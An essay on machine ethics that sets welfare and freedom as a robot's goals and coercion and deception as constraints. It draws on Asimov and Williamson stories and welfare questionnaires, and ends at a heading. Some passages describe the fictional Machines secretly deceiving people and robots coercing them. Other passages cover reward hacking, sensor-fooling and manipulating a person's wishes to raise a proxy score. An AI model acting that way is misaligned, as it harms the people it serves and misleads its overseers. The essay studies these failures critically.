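# Robots That Serve Human Welfare and Freedom Without Coercion or Deception

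## Goals for a robot and limits on how it may reach them

Machine ethics is the branch of AI ethics that deals with how robots and other machines should act when their choices affect people's welfare. Engineering ethics, by contrast, deals with the conduct of the people who design, sell and use machines. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in 1987, when he argued that intelligent machines would embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intended it. Before this century, most thinking on the subject appeared in science fiction, and some of those arguments are still sound.

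One design for an ethical robot has it pursue people's welfare (how well their lives go for them) and their freedom to run those lives themselves. In doing so, the robot may not coerce anyone, by force or threats, or deceive anyone, by causing false beliefs. Welfare and freedom are its objectives, the quantities its decision procedure tries to increase. The bans on coercion and deception are constraints, which are limits the robot must respect no matter how much this reduces welfare or freedom.

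A household robot might look after a man with diabetes who likes a slice of cake before bed, though his doctor would rather he went without. The robot can remind him of the doctor's advice, lie that the cake has gone mouldy, or hold the cupboard door shut. In this invented example, the reminder works on four evenings in ten, the lie on nine, and the door on all ten. If the robot's only objective is to maximise the number of evenings without cake, it will hold the door shut. A constraint against coercion alone would lead it to lie, while a constraint against deception alone would still let it hold the door shut. The robot will choose the reminder only if it has both constraints, and the man will then eat cake on six evenings in ten.

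The constraints make the robot less effective at reaching its goal, in this example by six slices of cake in ten evenings. The example also suggests that coercion and deception should be prohibited together, because when only one is prohibited, the other will often be the robot's best remaining option.

Engineers describe such a robot with three more terms. Its policy is the rule that says which action it takes in each situation, possibly with probabilities. The reward is a number that the robot receives after each step, in this case 1 for an evening without cake and 0 for an evening with it. The world model is the robot's internal prediction of what its own and other people's actions will lead to, and the figures of four, nine and ten evenings would come from there. The robot then looks for the policy that makes

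E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …]

as large as possible, where *r*₁ is the reward after the first step, *r*₂ the reward after the second, and so on, and E stands for the average that the world model predicts. The constraint is a separate condition: the policy must give every forbidden action a probability of zero. It does not enter the sum. A robot that merely lost half a point for each lie would still lie whenever a lie gained it more than half a point.

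The robot needs its world model to obey the constraints as much as to pursue the goal. Whether a sentence deceives depends on what the listener will come to believe, so a robot that cannot predict people's beliefs cannot tell which sentences it must avoid.

### Why "do no harm" and "obey" fell short

The best-known rules for robots, Isaac Asimov's three laws, do not cover freedom or honesty. The laws first appeared together in a 1942 story, and robots follow them in the stories collected in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws.

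The First Law combines a constraint, "do not injure", with a clause that works as an objective, "do not let anyone come to harm". A robot can satisfy the constraint by standing still, but the objective has no limit, since someone is always at some risk. The objective also takes priority over obeying orders. In the story "Little Lost Robot", robots work beside people who receive low and fairly safe doses of gamma radiation. Because of the clause about inaction, the robots keep rushing in to rescue people who are in no danger, and the radiation destroys the robots. The engineers therefore build a few robots without that clause. This creates a worse problem, because such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

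Critics outside fiction have mostly attacked the laws as unworkable. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, ask how a robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, or follow every order when even people get confused about what instructions mean. Langman, Capicotto and colleagues (2021), in *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America*, object that the laws use abstract concepts and require robots to make judgments from probabilities that are hard to calculate. Asimov may never have meant the laws as a specification. The engineer David Woods, in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), calls them a literary device, with plots that depend on the gaps between the laws.

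These objections are about competence, and better machines could overcome at least some of them. The harder objection is that people might not want to live with a robot even if it predicted harm perfectly and followed the rules to the letter. Two stories from the mid-twentieth century develop this objection in some detail.

### Welfare by force

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) begins when Underhill, a struggling salesman of clumsy household androids, finds that a rival shop has opened in his town. Small black robots called humanoids run the shop and offer their services on free trial. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm." Troynovant's essay *Perfect Servants*, which compares Williamson with Asimov, treats this as a shorter statement of Asimov's laws. The directive doesn't mention self-preservation but implies it,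 because a wrecked humanoid couldn't serve or guard anyone.

A humanoid asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for its care. When he replies that he prefers to run his own business and support his own family, it tells him he has no choice. When he drives through a stop light, a humanoid helping the police pulls him over and explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings. It says that every car will soon have a humanoid driver and that complete supervision will make a police force unnecessary. By the end of the story, the humanoids forbid people from doing anything that could be dangerous to them, and operate on the brains of those who resist. Their inventor, Sledge, built them to help humanity after a war had destroyed his planet, and has spent about fifty years running from them. He tries to destroy their central machine and fails. After the humanoids operate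 on him, he has no memory of his former life and says he is happy.

The humanoids are working as designed. They obey small orders but override risky ones, following the order of priority in Asimov's first two laws. Sledge's case is the most uncomfortable, because a robot that measured welfare by asking people how happy they were would count his operation as a success.

Some of what goes wrong for Underhill involves no coercion, though. One of his three salesmen quits because his new humanoid tells him he no longer has to work. A customer returns last week's android because she has seen something better. The bank, impressed by the newcomers' deposit, refuses him another loan. None of this involves force, or arguably even a threat, yet within two days he has lost most of what he could do with his life. A robot under a strict ban on coercion could do the same just by being better than he is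 at everything and charging nothing. I think this is the story's best argument for making freedom one of the robot's goals as well as banning coercion.

### Welfare by concealment

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*, raises the issue of honesty. In 2052, war has ended and four great computers called the Machines run the world economy, one for each region. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, notices small faults. Waste in the East's food industry has risen from about 0.001 per cent of output to just under 0.1 per cent, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. When asked for a reason, a Machine answers only that the matter "admits of no explanation".

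In Asimov's story, the regional officials tell Byerley about individual cases. Rama Vrasayana's iodine plant failed after the Machine let a more efficient competitor open in the same city. The Machine never warned him to modernise or merge, and he now works in the rival plant for less pay. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, left after a cave-in that was blamed on his calculations. He insists that he followed the Machine faithfully and that it first gave a different answer. He belongs to the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines.

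The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have concluded that humanity needs them, so they ease their opponents out of influential positions, harming each only slightly, and keep quiet about it to avoid anger and resistance. The study guide Shmoop quotes the line in which Calvin stretches the First Law to fit this behavior. She reasons that because the Machines work for all humanity, the harm they must prevent is harm to humanity.

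The concealment varied in degree. Vrasayana got silence, the officials got a refusal to explain, and Villafranca, if he is right, got a false answer. Most people would call the false answer a lie but hesitate to call the silence one.

Calvin defends the Machines by arguing that humanity never controlled its own future, because economic and environmental forces always dictated its choices, and that the Machines manage those forces better than people did. Her argument is serious, but it leaves out the harm their secrecy does in the story. Byerley, an elected leader, suspects the Society's members of sabotage and wants to suppress their movement. The Machines' silence has brought him close to political repression based on a mistaken account of the facts. It also prevents people from contesting a policy they do not know exists.

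Both stories work as counterexamples because they show how a robot can protect people from harm, obey them whenever it judges this safe, and still take away their freedom or their understanding of what is happening to them. They are not evidence of how likely such outcomes are, since they are fiction and their machines are far more competent than any that existed when the stories were written.

### Duties for the people behind the robot

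Other writers responded to problems with robot laws by moving the duties onto people. In 2009 Woods and the roboticist Robin Murphy proposed three replacement laws. Under the first, people may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Under the second, a robot must respond to people as their roles warrant, so it need not take orders from just anyone. Under the third, it must have enough independence to protect itself, as long as it hands over control smoothly. Woods gives the example of a robot at a ledge, which should not drive off unless a human needs it to.

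Part of their case was that robots of the time could not do things such as follow an open-ended conversation, and language models have since weakened that part. Their point about accountability still holds. After an accident, people look for whoever built, instructed or failed to supervise the machine. IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) objects that these laws, like the older ones, assume a robot capable of moral decisions. That objection is somewhat persuasive for the second and third laws, but hardly at all for the first, which binds only humans.

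The following year, a British group went further and wrote five rules for the designers, builders and users of robots. The group, convened by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities, included engineers, lawyers, social scientists and artists. As Boden and colleagues present the rules, robots should not be weapons, except for national security. They should comply with existing law, including fundamental rights and privacy. They should be safe and secure products. They should not exploit vulnerable users through deceptive design, and their machine nature should be transparent. Every robot should be traceable to a person who is legally responsible for it.

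The group found the rule on deception the hardest to word, and it does not ban all deception. A toy may give the impression of intelligence, as long as its owner can find out what it really is. The group worried that a manufacturer might wait until a user is attached to the toy and then claim that it has needs which cost money. No rule mentions coercion by name, although the group did delete a phrase that would have allowed robots "self-defence" capabilities, such as built-in tasers. The commentary on the second rule describes a care robot that sends a vulnerable person's health data to hospitals around the clock. According to the commentary, the benefit must be balanced against that person's privacy and right to control their own life, for instance by refusing treatment. This treats privacy and control as further goals to weigh, rather than as constraints that apply whatever the benefit.

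Boden and colleagues insist that robots are tools and that responsibility always lies with humans. Even if they are right, we still need machine ethics, because no designer is in the kitchen when the man with diabetes reaches for the cake, and the robot will follow its policy. A designer who has a duty not to build a deceptive robot must therefore translate that duty into part of the robot's decision procedure.

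### The two-part design

The proposed two-part design puts welfare and freedom in the robot's objective and uses constraints to rule out coercion and deception. Each part is necessary. A robot that is switched off coerces and deceives nobody, so a robot needs goals as well as prohibitions. Freedom has to be one of the goals because losses like Underhill's can happen without force. But a robot that only tried to increase total freedom might bully one person to give several others more options, so the ban on coercion is also needed.

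All four notions are still vague. Sledge's contentment after surgery makes it unclear what a measure of welfare should count, and a robot that optimizes a bad measure could do a lot of damage. Freedom needs a measure too, and some researchers have proposed one, called empowerment, as a replacement for Asimov's laws. Welfare and freedom can also conflict, as when the man with diabetes freely chooses the cake.

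The prohibitions also raise problems. Somebody has to decide where a warning becomes a threat, and whether the Machine deceived Vrasayana by saying nothing. An absolute constraint would forbid a robot to hold the door shut or lie about the mould even if tonight's slice would kill the man and he won't listen, and many people would want it to do one or the other. Enforcement is difficult even where the rule is clear. Engineers can check each proposed action against a formal rule before the robot carries it out, or they can give the robot's language model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. A formal check could probably catch a robot arm holding a door shut against someone. Catching a misleading silence is much harder, because it requires knowing what the person believes and what they would have wanted to be told.

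## What welfare is and how quality of life is measured

A robot designed to increase welfare needs a numerical measure of it, and the choice of measure largely determines what the robot will do. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, but doctors and health economists have had to measure it anyway. Different questionnaires of theirs can rank the same two robots in opposite orders.

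### Pleasure, satisfied desires and objective goods

Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, even if they never find out. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

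Suppose that Elsa, who lives in a care home, talks to a companion robot every evening. The robot remembers her stories and answers warmly, though it feels nothing. These talks are the best part of her day. She wants somebody to care about her and believes that the robot does. A hedonist would call the robot a success because Elsa enjoys the talks, but a desire theorist would say it fails on the point that matters most to her, because nobody actually cares about her. If Elsa wanted only a patient listener and knew that the robot felt nothing, the desire theorist would call it a success too. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as a good would say that her life lacks it in both cases.

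People who write about care robots disagree along these lines. Wachsmuth (2018), in *Robots Like Me*, argues that a robot may not need to care about people to improve their well-being, and that behaving as if it cares may be enough. He points out that doctors and nurses learn to keep some emotional distance, and that we can only infer what other people feel. Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, summarise the opposite view, held by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, that people feel cared for by a robot only if they are deluded about what it is, and that we do them a disservice by encouraging the delusion.

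Wachsmuth suggests that worries about deception and dignity might ease if the people concerned did not seem affected. That would satisfy only a hedonist, because Elsa can fail to get what she wants without noticing. His comparison with nurses is also weaker than it looks, because a nurse who keeps her distance usually still wants the patient to get better.

His examples from physical care are more persuasive. A 75-year-old told him that a feeding robot might be preferable to a nurse, because the person eating would control when the spoon came. Someone else would rather have a robot's help with dressing than be naked in front of a nurse. He happened to hear these remarks, so they are weak evidence of how common such preferences are, but they suggest that control over one's day can be part of welfare as well as freedom.

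### How questionnaires turn answers into scores

The World Health Organization's WHOQOL-BREF has 26 questions about the last two weeks, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Two are about quality of life and health in general. The rest fall into four domains: physical health (7 questions), psychological health (6), social relationships (3) and environment (8, on matters such as safety, money and transport). To score a domain, researchers reverse the negatively worded questions, average the answers and convert the average to a range from 0 to 100. Someone who answers 4, 3 and 2 to the social questions averages 3, the midpoint, and so scores 50. The standard scoring has no overall total, so if a robot raised someone's environment score by ten points and lowered their social score by ten, somebody would have to decide whether that was an improvement.

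The Satisfaction With Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, leaves that decision to the respondent. It consists of five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, which gives a total between 5 and 35. They judge their lives by their own standards, so the scale comes closer to a desire theory than to hedonism. The drawback is that researchers cannot tell from the total why it changed.

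EQ-5D covers only health. Respondents describe their health today in five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version has three levels for each dimension, and a newer one has five. Economists use surveys of the general public to assign a value to each combination of answers. In one common method, the time trade-off, they ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. If the answer is seven, the state has a value of 0.7. Full health has a value of 1, death has a value of 0, and states people consider worse than death have negative values.

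Multiplying the value by the number of years someone spends in that state gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Take Ada, an imagined woman of 82 who has some problems with walking, washing and her usual activities, moderate pain and no anxiety. Under the British values that the economist Paul Dolan published in 1997 for the three-level version, the calculation is

1 − 0.081 − 0.069 − 0.104 − 0.036 − 0.123 = 0.587

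The first deduction applies to any state short of full health, and the others are for walking, washing, usual activities and pain. Five years in this state give 0.587 × 5 = 2.935 QALYs. A robot that removed Ada's pain and changed nothing else would raise her value to 0.710 and her five-year total to 3.55, a gain of 0.615 QALYs. A health service willing to pay £20,000 per QALY could justify spending about £12,300 on the robot.

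ICECAP-O is a quality-of-life measure that Joanna Coast and other health economists developed for older people after interviews about what mattered to them. It covers five attributes: love and friendship, thinking about the future without concern, doing things that make one feel valued, enjoyment, and independence, which the developers call control. Each has four levels. The questions are about what people are able to have or do, an idea the developers took from Amartya Sen's work on capabilities. None are about health. Values run from 0, for no capability in any attribute, to 1, for full capability in all five.

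### Two robot services, ranked both ways

Suppose Ada can have one of two robot services. The planner runs her day. It gets her up at seven, brings her painkillers on time, and does the cooking and shopping before she has thought about them. The helper waits until she asks and then helps her do things herself. With the helper, she tends to put off taking her painkillers, so she stays in moderate pain. The answers below are invented, and the values are the British ones for each questionnaire.

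| | Planner | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| EQ-5D: walking, washing, usual activities | some problems with each | some problems with each |
| EQ-5D: pain | none | moderate |
| EQ-5D: anxiety or depression | none | none |
| **EQ-5D value** | **0.71** | **0.59** |
| ICECAP-O: love and friendship, future, enjoyment | second-highest level for each | second-highest level for each |
| ICECAP-O: doing things that make her feel valued | a few | many |
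| ICECAP-O: control | independent in a few things | independent in many things |
| **ICECAP-O value** | **0.74** | **0.87** |

The planner scores higher on EQ-5D, and the helper scores higher on ICECAP-O. The ICECAP-O result doesn't depend on the exact values, because the helper does at least as well on every attribute. Even if the pain lowered Ada's answer on enjoyment by one level, the helper would still score higher, at 0.82 to 0.74.

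Both questionnaires work as intended, since only EQ-5D is meant to measure health. But a robot with EQ-5D as its objective would tend to become the planner, and its score would not reflect what Ada had lost. The choice of questionnaire also matters for a design that has freedom as a second objective. If EQ-5D is the measure of welfare, the freedom objective must account for all of Ada's interest in running her own day. With ICECAP-O, her control counts towards both welfare and freedom, and the designers should at least know that they are counting it twice.

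ICECAP-O's question about control is also ambiguous when a robot provides the help, because it is worded in terms of independence. The person with the feeding robot might answer "completely independent", because no nurse decides when the spoon comes, or "not at all", because a machine does the feeding.

### Adaptation, changing standards and answers by proxy

All of these questionnaires rest on the assumption that a better score means a better life. One reason to doubt this is that people adapt to their circumstances, though often only partly. In 1978 the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues asked people to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. Lottery winners averaged 4.0, people paralysed in accidents about 3.0, and a comparison group 3.8. Many readers were surprised that the paralysed group's average was above the midpoint. The study was small and asked people only once. Richard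 Lucas followed people over many years in German and British surveys (2007) and found that those who became disabled lost life satisfaction and recovered little of it.

Some adaptation is clearly good. If Ada can no longer garden and grows to love the radio, her life has improved. The troubling cases are adaptive preferences, where people stop wanting things because they can't have them. After a year with the planner, Ada might no longer want to cook or choose when she gets up, and her life-satisfaction score might have returned to its original level. A hedonist could accept this as a recovery, and so could a simple desire theorist, since Ada now has most of what she wants. An objective-list theorist would say that the robot has left her with less of what makes a life good, and that she has got used to it. Sledge's contentment after his operation is a more extreme case of the same problem.

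Telling the robot to ignore contentment that comes from adaptation could easily justify paternalism. Outsiders often assume that disabled people's lives are worse than those people report, and a robot that dismissed their answers as adaptation would insult them in the same way. A more modest approach is to consider how the preference changed. If Ada stopped cooking while the kitchen was open to her and the robot was ready to help, her new preference deserves more weight than if the robot had always cooked before she could start.

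A related problem for comparisons over time is response shift, in which a person's answers can change because their standards, priorities or idea of quality of life have changed. Suppose Ada rates her life at 6 out of 10 before the robot arrives and at 6 again three months later. When asked to look back, she now rates the earlier period at 4. Either the robot brought a two-point gain that her higher standards hid, or she remembers the earlier period as worse than it was. Researchers call this retrospective question a "then-test", and its result alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

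People with advanced dementia often can't answer such questions, so someone else must answer for them. In the Quality of Life in Late-Stage Dementia scale, or QUALID, a carer rates 11 items on the person's behaviour over the past week, such as smiling, crying and discomfort. Totals run from 11 to 55, and lower scores mean better quality of life. *The Reliability and Validity of the Norwegian Version* (2015) reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.79 for QUALID, on a measure of how closely the items vary together that has a maximum of 1. That is respectable, but alpha doesn't measure whether the carer sees the resident's life as the resident does.

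For people with milder dementia, researchers often use the Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease scale (QoL-AD). The patient and a carer can each complete it, and the usual combined score counts the patient's answers double. Carers generally give lower ratings than patients. They may notice problems that patients have forgotten, or their own tiredness may lower their ratings. A robot that saved a carer two hours of work a day could raise the carer's ratings without helping the patient.

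Scores also change over time. Mjørud, Røsvik and colleagues (2014), in *Variables Associated with Change in Quality of Life among Persons with Dementia*, followed 198 nursing-home residents for ten months, and the average QUALID score worsened from 20.6 to 22.9. A robot that kept scores steady over such a period might therefore be helping residents, but only a comparison group could show this.

### Asking developers to measure well-being

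In 2020 the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 7010-2020, a document on how to assess the effects of autonomous and intelligent systems on human well-being. It recommends that developers first work out whom a system will affect, including people who never use it. They then choose indicators, collect data, analyse the results and revise the system, repeating this process over the system's life. The indicators come from 12 domains: affect (feelings), satisfaction with life, psychological well-being, health, work, education, community, culture, economy, environment, human settlements and government. Developers can take many of them from established surveys and official statistics.

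The result is a dashboard with no single total or pass mark, so it is useless as a reward for a robot, but it is probably the right format for the people supervising one. In Williamson's story, the work domain would have shown at once that people like Underhill were losing their livelihoods, even if the scores for feelings looked good. The broadest domains are less practical for a small company. A firm with 500 robots in people's kitchens could track its customers' mood and health, but it is unlikely to detect its own effect on a city's culture or government. The document is also voluntary, so a company can ignore it, or carry out the assessment and change nothing.

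*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) describes the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test designed to score large language models on human flourishing. These models power chatbots and, increasingly, robots' speech. The test covers seven dimensions: character and virtue, close relationships, happiness and life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, mental and physical health, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. The developers set 90 out of 100 as the threshold for strong alignment because they considered a perfect score unrealistic. No model they tested reached 90 in every dimension.

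That result is more than a year old, and newer models may do better. A larger limitation is that the benchmark tests language models and doesn't follow the people who use them. A robot could give excellent advice about friendship to an owner who still has no visitors for months. The list of dimensions is also a theory of welfare that people can dispute. Many religious people would think a list without faith incomplete, while many atheists would object if a robot lost marks for neglecting faith when it helps them.

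### What the trials of Paro measured

Researchers have run a fairly large number of randomised trials to test whether Paro, a robotic baby harp seal for people with dementia, improves its users' welfare. Paro weighs about as much as a newborn baby, responds to touch and sound, moves its flippers and makes seal-like noises. Some critics think it deceives the people who cuddle it, but the trials don't test this.

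The largest of them is *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017). It recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities in Queensland, Australia, and randomly assigned each facility to one of three conditions. In nine facilities, residents spent 15 minutes alone with Paro three times a week for ten weeks. In ten, they had the same sessions with a Paro whose robotic features were switched off, which made it a plush toy. The other nine continued with their usual care. Observers coded videos of the residents, and care staff filled in a questionnaire about agitation.

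The plush toy is the best feature of this design because it separates the effect of the robotics from the effect of a visitor arriving with something soft to hold. After ten weeks, residents looked at the working Paro more than at the toy, with an effect size of 0.61. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations; researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Residents also talked to the working Paro somewhat more (0.29). Paro did better than usual care on visible pleasure (0.20) and on agitation in the videos (0.12), but not significantly better than the toy on either. The staff questionnaire showed no difference in agitation between the three groups.

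Moyle and colleagues also found signs that the novelty wore off. Residents showed clearly more pleasure with Paro than with the toy in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the fifth. Five weeks after the sessions ended, Paro had no detectable benefit. Anger was higher in the Paro group than under usual care in weeks one and five, mostly because a few residents disliked being interrupted, other people handling the seal, or having it taken away. The agitation result is weaker because many staff did not complete the questionnaire. The trial's main outcomes were engagement, mood and agitation, and it did not include a quality-of-life score. After ten weeks, the soft toy did about as well as Paro on the pleasure coding, the measure that would most interest a hedonist. The researchers conclude that a soft toy may be a reasonable choice when money is short.

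A Norwegian trial by Nina Jøranson and colleagues (2016) did measure quality of life. The researchers randomly assigned ten nursing-home units, with 53 participating residents, to usual care or to group sessions with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks. They administered QUALID before the first session, just after the last and three months later. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, report that the overall result was not significant (p = 0.12) but the result for residents with severe dementia was (p = 0.008). In that subgroup, quality of life held steady with Paro and declined without it. This is plausible, given how QUALID scores drift, but it comes from part of a small sample. The trial also didn't compare Paro with a plush toy, so the benefit could have come from the group activity.

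Other trials have mostly failed to find an effect on quality of life. In the first phase of a nursing home study, *Social robots in advanced dementia* compared 33 patients who had Paro, 30 who had a small humanoid robot called NAO, and 38 who had neither. It reports no significant difference in QUALID scores. A table of earlier trials in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* includes two that used the QoL-AD. One compared Paro with a reading group, with nine people in each condition, and found an improvement. The other compared Paro with activities such as crafts and bingo, with 17 people in each condition, and found no improvement.

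Interviews give a more favourable picture than the scores. *How do "robopets" impact the health and well-being of residents* (Abbott, Orr and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 19 studies of robotic pets in care homes. Residents and staff described benefits for loneliness, depression and quality of life, but the pooled randomised trials showed no significant effect on any of the three. Perhaps the scales are too crude to detect an enjoyable quarter of an hour. People who enjoyed the robots may also have said more about them than the residents, relatives and nurses who disliked them.

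The review did find a significant reduction in agitation with Paro, with an effect size of 0.32 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.61. Seven years later, Kim and Jeon found the same effect size, but their interval ran from −0.07 to 0.71, which includes zero. They used a different set of trials and a statistical method that is more cautious when there are few trials. Reasonable choices by reviewers can therefore determine whether the effect on agitation is statistically significant.

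Kim and Jeon pooled five trials of various care robots, with 472 participants, and found an effect size of 0.15 for quality of life. The confidence interval runs from −0.41 to 0.71, so the average effect could be a moderate harm or a fairly large benefit. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. One problem is that residents and staff know whether a robot is in the room. The trials also used different instruments, including one on frailty, that reflect different ideas of quality of life, so the average is hard to interpret.

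Some newer trials make quality of life their main outcome. *Social robotics to support older people with dementia* describes a pilot with 20 people at an Italian day centre, which uses the QoL-AD to measure quality of life as the patients themselves perceive it. IMSERSO, Spain's institute for older people and social services, registered a larger trial of group sessions, *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Robot Therapy With the Paro Robot* (2023), which uses the same scale with 123 people at 15 sites.

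A care robot can also affect carers' welfare, which makes its success harder to judge. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compared weekly sessions with sessions three times a week over a month, for 85 people with dementia in six facilities. The more frequent sessions significantly reduced the burden on carers. The residents' own symptoms improved by a smaller amount that was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The researchers attribute the lack of significance to their sample size, and they may be right, though the data are also compatible with no effect on the residents. If Paro had no effect on the residents, it would still have improved the carers' welfare, and whether that counted as success would depend on whether its designers had included carers in its objective.

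## What goes wrong when a robot maximises a welfare score

A robot that maximises a welfare score can make someone's life worse while the score improves. The argument has two premises. The first is that every score leaves out something that matters to the person, as EQ-5D leaves out Ada's wish to run her own day. The second is that a robot with limited time and money will eventually take them from what the score omits and spend them on what it includes. If both are true, a robot that raises the score far enough will reach a point where each further gain does the person more harm than good.

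If the robot maximises Ada's answer to a single question about life satisfaction, it can raise that answer without improving her life, even though she can take everything into account when she answers. Whether the robot takes resources from things the score omits depends on how hard it optimises, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a robot has twelve hours a day for Ada. It can spend them on her safety, on keeping her company, or on self-direction, which means standing by while she does things slowly in her own way. Each has diminishing returns, so let its value to her be the square root of the hours spent on it. Her welfare is then

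*W* = √*s* + √*c* + √*d*, where *s* + *c* + *d* = 12

The designers have sensors for falls and conversation but none for self-direction, so the robot's score is only √*s* + √*c*. The robot starts with ten hours on self-direction and moves time to the other two as long as its score improves.

| Safety (hours) | Company (hours) | Self-direction (hours) | Robot's score | Ada's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
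| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At first the robot raises both the score and Ada's welfare, as its designers hoped. Once each activity has four hours, the score keeps rising but her welfare falls, and she ends up worse off than before the robot changed anything. A trial that stopped at the third row would have missed this decline.

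### The theorem and its conditions

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the robot's score, or proxy, covers only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. The person's utility *U* rises with every attribute. The possible states *s* are those where *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. *C* also rises with every attribute, so increasing one leaves less room to increase the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

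The theorem concerns the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as some level *u*:

{ *s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* }

Suppose this set is compact for every *u*. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Then maximising any incomplete proxy, with any algorithm, eventually brings the person's utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is, as long as the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the set is not compact for some *u*, there is at least one incomplete proxy that a robot could maximise without this result.

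Diminishing returns like Ada's are one way to make the set compact, given some further technical assumptions. The floor limits the damage. Self-direction can't go below zero hours in the table, so Ada ends up only 0.26 points worse off than at the start. If the robot could gain more safety by locking away her knives and her front-door key, she could lose much more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. A balanced system achieves 5 on each, a total of 20. If the designers score only revenue and engagement, the system gets about 7.1 on each and nothing on the others, a total of 14.1. Scoring any other pair leads to a similar decline.

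The theorem shows where unlimited optimisation leads, but not how soon. A robot that optimises poorly might never get past the third row of Ada's table. Real robots also waste resources, and fixing that waste can improve safety without taking an hour from anything else. The argument therefore matters most for robots that optimise well, and some experiments support it in that case. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes work by Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also cites a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues. As optimisation pressure increased in that study, the proxy score kept rising, while a separate score standing in for the true goal rose and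 then fell, much as Ada's welfare does.

### Raising the score without improving lives

Even a score that covered everything could go wrong, because a robot might find ways to raise it that its designers never intended.

A robot can raise its welfare score by fooling the sensor instead of making people better off. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned as the values of more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people are happy. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, if powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused him of caring more about drama than truth, since even simple neural networks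 can learn to tell a smiley face from a human one.

Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise a smiley face as unusual, but its training examples would not settle whether to count it as happiness. Hibbard is probably right about smiley faces, which designers could add to the training examples as something not to count. However, they would have to think of every such case before the machine found it. A household robot with a happiness sensor could also raise its score without molecular engineering, by taking its readings just after dessert.

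A robot can also change a person to make her easier to satisfy. Hibbard's 2003 post *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* quotes an earlier form of Yudkowsky's objection, which mentions "euphoride", a drug that causes euphoria. People on the drug would really be smiling, so a better sensor would not help. Yudkowsky added that the machine would seem to work until it had the power to do something like this. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine uses a model of the world to predict long-term effects. Such predictions help only if the score counts those effects as bad, and lifelong euphoria would score very well.

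Less drastic changes to people's wishes are more likely in a home. Suppose a robot's score is the percentage of Ada's wishes that come true. She wants ten things this week, and the robot can arrange six. It scores 60 per cent if it arranges those six, and 100 per cent if it also talks her out of the other four. It might do this without threats or false statements, for example by sighing about the weather. Not every change of this kind is bad. A good physiotherapist might get Ada to enjoy walking because it is good for her. But the robot would encourage any change that made her easier to please, whether or not it was good for her.

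When a score adds up several people's welfare, the robot can sacrifice one person's welfare to raise the total. For example, a care-home resident might call out at night, lowering the welfare of each of her twenty neighbours by one point. Moving her to a distant room would lower hers by fifteen. A robot that maximises the total would move her, for a net gain of five. A ban on coercion would stop the robot from moving her against her will, but it could still spend all its time with residents who are easier to cheer up. A later version of Hibbard's proposal gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that the machine concentrates on unhappy people. If the neighbours are happy either way, doubling the weight of the resident's loss would make it count as thirty points, which is more than the combined loss of twenty neighbours but less than that of forty.

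### What happens when approval is the score

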